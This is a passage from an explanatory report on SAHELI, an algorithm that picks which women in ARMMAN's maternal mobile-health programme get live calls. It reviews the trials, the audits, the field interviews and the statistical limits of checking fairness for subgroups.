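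Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation*, reanalysed this trial because the original analysis had two weaknesses. Standard tests assume that people's results are independent, but whether one woman gets a call depends on who else is in her group. Comparing whole groups also adds noise from women whom nobody called. Boehmer and colleagues instead ran the same ranking on the group without calls, to find the women whom staff would have called there:

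effect of a call = average outcome of women called − average outcome of women who would have been called

In simulations, this usually cut the margin of error by about two-thirds. The older method could need groups up to ten times as large to match that precision.

Even so, the reanalysis found no clear average benefit from the two-step method's calls over ten weeks. For decision-focused learning, the lower end of the margin of error was around zero. The results were clearer for women near the top of the list, whom staff called in the first weeks. These women benefited under decision-focused learning and, after adjustment for differences between the groups, under the two-step method too. Following the women for 25 weeks suggested that the effects lasted.

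If calls near the bottom of the list achieve little, a programme could give them to people it would otherwise neglect and lose little total benefit. The trial doesn't prove that those calls achieve nothing, but it gives a reason to take the calls for a guaranteed minimum from the end of the list.

### From listening to health

Listening is only a proxy, so Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*, also studied whether calls changed what women knew and did. They randomly assigned 34,453 women, registered in three monthly cohorts, to two groups. In one group, decision-focused learning chose which women staff would call, and the other group got no such calls. In early 2024, staff tried to call about 4,500 women in the first group. The researchers listed the same number of women in the second group whom the algorithm would have chosen.

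Listening rose by 3.6% among the women chosen for calls and fell by 8.5% among their counterparts. Interviewers who did not know which group each woman was in then phoned 3,024 women who had given birth. Someone answered in 84% of cases, and 1,554 women, or 51%, completed the interview. Response rates were similar in the two groups, which makes it less likely that non-response biased the comparison.

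The main results cover 22 questions in the first two cohorts.

| Topic | Questions, with p-values |
|---|---|
| Supplements after birth | Taking iron, 0.098; taking calcium, 0.041 |
| Supplements in pregnancy | Enough iron, 0.78; enough calcium, 0.99 |
| Purpose of supplements | Names the pill that prevents anaemia, 0.47; names the pill for bones, 0.98 |
| Birth weight | Says she knows it, 1.00; gives an answer scored as correct, 0.008 |
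| Baby care | Feeding the first milk, 0.67; when to feed it, 0.71; feeding at night, 0.10; care of the umbilical cord, 0.35; how a baby responds to talk, 0.41 |
| Anxiety | Told her husband, 0.88; he took her to a doctor, 0.37 |
| Use of the messages | Hears them regularly, 0.66; discusses them, 0.63; reasons for listening, 0.60; family knows about them, 0.61; family listens, 0.66; answers around other people, 0.63; answers when busy, 0.80 |

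Dasgupta and colleagues emphasise three improvements. After birth, 30.6% of women who got a call took calcium, compared with 24.4% of the others, and 28.3% took iron, compared with 23.4%. A question about birth weight was answered correctly by 83.6% of women who got a call and 76.6% of the others. The researchers describe all three differences as statistically significant, but the result for iron misses the usual threshold.

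The other two are also less certain than they look. If calls had no effect and the 22 questions were independent, the chance of at least two p-values below 0.05 would still be about 30%. A common correction for testing this many questions requires a p-value below 0.0023, and none of them is that low. The question about birth weight is also ambiguous. The correct answers were "2.5" and "more than 2.5", presumably in kilograms, so a mother who accurately reported a smaller baby would have scored zero. The difference could reflect heavier babies instead of better knowledge, which might be the more important result if the calls caused it.

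The third cohort showed no significant difference. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that the women in this cohort already listened more, so they learned less from extra listening. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the data.

The comparison is also imbalanced because the group that got calls includes only women who answered the health worker's call, 77% of those chosen, while the other group includes women who might not have answered one. Matching women by Whittle index and surveying only those who pick up the phone reduce this imbalance but may not remove it. The study gives encouraging but weak evidence that calls improve health behaviour. It compared calls with no calls, so it can't show that choosing women by algorithm improves their health more than calling them in rotation.

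### Who got calls and who gained

In *Increasing Impact of Mobile Health Programs*, Verma, Singh and colleagues (2022) checked whether a policy that maximises engagement favoured better-off women by comparing the women who got calls with everyone enrolled. Women without formal education made up 5.5% of those who got calls and 2.8% of those enrolled. Women from households with a monthly income of 5,000 to 10,000 rupees made up almost 40% of those who got calls and around 30% of those enrolled. This matched ARMMAN's aim of favouring women with less education and income, although the reward did not explicitly favour them.

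The audit measured access. *SAHELI for Mobile Health Programs in Maternal and Child Care*, by Verma, Singh and colleagues, reports outcomes for 5,000 women followed for three months in 2022 and compared with a similar group that got no live calls. SAHELI prevented 30.5% of the drops in engagement, and women listened for an average of 12 seconds more. The paper describes the extra listening as 46.4% more exposure to the messages, but that percentage is relative to the decline in the comparison group's listening, not its total listening.

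The least engaged quarter gained the most. Their listening rose by 69 seconds, 39 seconds more than the rise in the least engaged quarter of the comparison group. The comparison matters because people at an unusually low point tend to recover somewhat without help. By a rough calculation, the least engaged quarter accounted for 82% of all the extra listening, and everyone else gained about 3 seconds each. Women who enrolled late in pregnancy also gained more than those who enrolled early.

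In this programme, maximising benefit largely served women who were doing badly, as in the variant of the three-group example where the neediest group gains most. But the gain is small in absolute terms. Even 39 seconds over three months is less than the length of one message. That average includes women who never got a call, so it understates the effect on those who got one.

### Women the algorithm never considered

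These results leave out some of the women who were doing worst. Before ranking anyone, SAHELI removed women who had not listened to any message in the previous six weeks. ARMMAN had found that some of these women had registered a wrong number or were not pregnant, so calling them would waste scarce time. The study of health behaviour had a similar rule, which removed more than two in five of the 34,453 registered women before the algorithm selected anyone, leaving 19,970.

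Silence can also mean that a woman's husband has the phone, the phone has no credit or the network is poor. These problems are more common among marginalised women, so the rule probably removes some women who greatly need help along with the wrong numbers. Once they are excluded, the algorithm cannot choose them, whatever reward or welfare function it uses.

A better test of whether a phone number works would let the program exclude fewer people. The developers considered making automated calls to unresponsive numbers first, and ARMMAN began asking new participants to confirm their number by calling ARMMAN and hanging up.

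Two safeguards apply to every woman. SAHELI never withholds the recorded messages, and anyone can request a live call for free. Both work best for women who still have access to a phone and know about the service. In the 2021 trial, women's requests led to fewer than a tenth as many calls as staff initiated, so calls on request added little to the algorithm's list and did not replace it.

The priority of women who remain on the list depends on what staff record at enrolment. The developers tried predicting a woman's behaviour from enrolment details such as age, education and income (average error in the predicted probabilities 0.40), from her first six weeks of listening (0.38), and from both (0.37). They chose the enrolment details, despite the slightly larger error, because these spread women more evenly across the clusters. Verma and colleagues call this more "equitable", but evenly sized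 clusters are a technical convenience and do not make the allocation fair.

An error of 0.40 is large for a probability, even if some of it comes from noise in short individual records. Two women with the same enrolment details and the same recent engagement get the same priority, however differently they would respond to a call. The enrolment details can also be guesses, because instead of asking about income, hospital staff often estimated it from the husband's occupation, the woman's phone or their general impression of the family.

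ARMMAN does not record caste or religion, partly because asking in a crowded hospital could expose women to harm. Leaving out this information protects their privacy, but it also prevents auditors from checking whether the algorithm neglects a caste or religious group.

### How the lists changed health workers' work

*Public Health Calls for/with AI* (Ismail, Thakkar and colleagues, 2023) examines how the system worked in practice, based on 24 interviews, two group discussions and about 90 hours of observation in Mumbai in 2022. Some of the researchers were from ARMMAN and Google, so this was not an independent evaluation. They interviewed health workers, managers and developers but no mothers, so the study does not show how it feels to be called or passed over.

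The software chose whom to call, but callers still decided what to say. Each week, callers received a list in a mobile app and made up to three attempts to reach each woman. The app showed her name, age, stage of pregnancy and the results of earlier attempts, but not her listening history. The designers kept the algorithm in the background so that it would not influence the conversation, so callers had to find out for themselves why a woman had stopped listening. Ismail and colleagues suggest showing callers more information, but warn that people can defer too readily to a computer's suggestions.

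Callers also seem to have misunderstood what the list represented. One told the researchers, "we know we are targeting those who need this call the most". The index ranks women by expected gain, which overlapped with need in SAHELI but may not elsewhere. A health worker who believes the list already contains the neediest women has less reason to ask who is missing.

Callers dealt with practical problems as well as offering encouragement. Husbands answered about 40% of the calls, according to the leader of the call-centre team. When a husband answered, callers tried to find a time when he would be at home, asked him to record the messages or changed the number. They also corrected delivery dates so that the messages would match the stage of pregnancy. In a later survey, about half of the 134 women and relatives who remembered a call said that information about the programme had made listening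 more regular, while 22% said the call had not really helped. Only 8% credited a new time slot, and the developers told Ismail and colleagues that changing the time had not raised engagement.

The model treats every call as the same, but a call's effect may depend on who makes it. Hospital supervisors had often met the women in person, and they got through more often than call-centre staff and had longer conversations. They could also call in the evening, when women were more likely to have the phone, while the call centre worked fixed hours. Supervisors usually called the women who had registered at a hospital, and the call centre called many of the others. Women with nominally equal access could therefore receive quite different help.

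Calling the least engaged women also strained the callers, because many of those calls went unanswered. One complained that "none of my calls are connecting" that day. The programme responded by leaving out women who had never answered a message, which protected morale but meant that the women who were hardest to reach got no calls.

Some of the most valuable calls reached women who had miscarried or lost a child and were still getting messages about pregnancy or baby care. Callers comforted them and stopped the messages. The women could have stopped the messages themselves by ringing a number, but many did not know how. An algorithm that maximises engaged weeks gets no reward for such a call and may even lose some.

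Staff and developers agreed that a fair model should reach marginalised women, and they tried to make each version fairer than the last, but they never defined fairness or decided when a model would be fair enough. This became a problem when early results from a later trial showed a smaller advantage over rotation than in 2021. Ismail and colleagues suggest that the newer model may have chosen more marginalised and less engaged women. If so, the smaller advantage might be an acceptable trade-off for reaching them. But without a definition of fairness or a measure of how much engagement ARMMAN would give up for it, nobody can tell a fairer model from one that works less well.

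### What each kind of check can reveal

SAHELI's researchers used several kinds of check, which find different problems.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Effects of policies that nobody has tried, over long periods | Anything the model of people's behaviour leaves out |
| Off-policy evaluation | How a new policy might have done with real past participants | Effects on people whom the old policy rarely or never helped |
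| Randomised trial | Whether a policy improves outcomes on average | Harm to small groups, and effects after the trial ends |
| Audit by subgroup | Which groups get support and how they fare | Groups that nobody recorded, and reasons for a difference |
| Monitoring after launch | Broken data and changes in behaviour | What would have happened without the policy |

Off-policy evaluation becomes much less reliable as the number of decisions grows. Suppose the old policy gave every woman a 20% chance of a call each week, and a new policy would call a certain kind of woman three weeks in a row. Only 0.8% (0.2³) of past records for such women would match the new policy, so each matching record would have to count 125 times. If the old policy never called anyone twice in three weeks, no records would match.

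Decision-focused learning adds another risk. It trains the model to maximise the off-policy estimate itself, so the model can learn to exploit errors in the estimate. In SAHELI's case, the evaluation still identified the better method before anyone made a call. Wang and colleagues had estimated about three times as many extra messages heard under decision-focused learning as under the two-step method, and the later trial found about three times as many prevented drops. These are different outcomes, and the close match is partly luck.

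Monitoring revealed problems that had not been obvious from past records or the first trial. Sudden spikes in engagement came from events such as network outages, and the team removed the affected groups from the training data. On another occasion, results were poor because the format of ARMMAN's data had changed. A first call brought back 30% of non-engaged women, but a repeat call three weeks later brought back only 20%, so the team extended the minimum gap between calls from three weeks to twelve.

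The longer gap also limits how often staff can call the same women. It works like the ceiling in ProbFair, though its purpose was efficiency. But it can't ensure that everyone gets a call, because about 20,000 women were enrolling each month and 1,000 calls a week is enough for only about one in five of them.

### Why a trial can miss harm to a group

Researchers usually choose the size of a trial so that it is likely to detect the expected average effect. A trial of that size may be too small to detect a loss in one group, as in the three-group example. Suppose a programme tests the benefit-maximising policy against a lottery among all patients. The policy raises the average chance of being engaged from 17/30 to 19/30, a gain of 6.7 percentage points, but lowers group B's chance by the same amount, from 26.7% to 20%.

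The number of people needed in each arm of the trial, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect, is approximately

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₁ and p₀ are the chances of being engaged under the new and old policies. For the average effect, this gives about 840 people per arm. If a third of them are like the patients in B, each arm has 280 such people, and the standard error of the effect on them is 3.6 points. The trial then has only a 46% chance of detecting their loss. It would probably report a significant overall benefit and no significant effect on B.

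Harm to smaller groups is harder to detect. If a tenth of B's patients spoke a minority language and suffered the same loss, each arm would include 28 of them. The trial would have about a 9% chance of detecting their loss, and a 28% chance of finding that the policy appeared to help them. A trial would need almost 19,000 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the harm.

Even the 2021 trial was too small for this purpose. If 2.8% of its participants had no formal education, as in the later audit, each group included about 215 such women. With about half of them engaged in a given week, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 14 percentage points or more. The index's average effect on the whole group was about 1 point per week.

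If staff are concerned about a particular group, the programme can recruit more of its members, combine several trials or measure each person over more weeks. It should also decide in advance which groups to examine, because testing many groups afterwards will produce some false alarms. If the numbers are still small, the programme should report the range of plausible effects.

### Fairness-adjusted policies in the field

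None of SAHELI's published field trials tested a policy adjusted for fairness. In 2022, Verma and colleagues described building group priorities into the algorithm's objective as future work, and they reported no trial of such a policy in their account of the full five years. Other researchers used ARMMAN's data to design welfare functions and plain-language rewards, but their results come from simulations, which do not show how real women would respond.

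The closest thing to a field test is the 2021 rotation group, because calling women in order of enrolment ignores expected benefit and eventually reaches everyone. Rotation prevented 521 fewer drops than the index did. This difference is a rough estimate of how many more drops strict equality of access might lead to, but it is uncertain (p = 0.098). It is also of little use for judging milder corrections, such as reserving a fifth of the calls for women who have never had one.

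Boehmer and colleagues' method suggests how to test a milder correction without an enormous trial. The standard and adjusted policies would choose many of the same women, who add noise without helping to distinguish the policies. Researchers could produce both lists for every group at the start and compare results only for women who appear on just one list. They could then measure the adjusted policy's harm among women who lose a call under it and its benefit among those who gain one.
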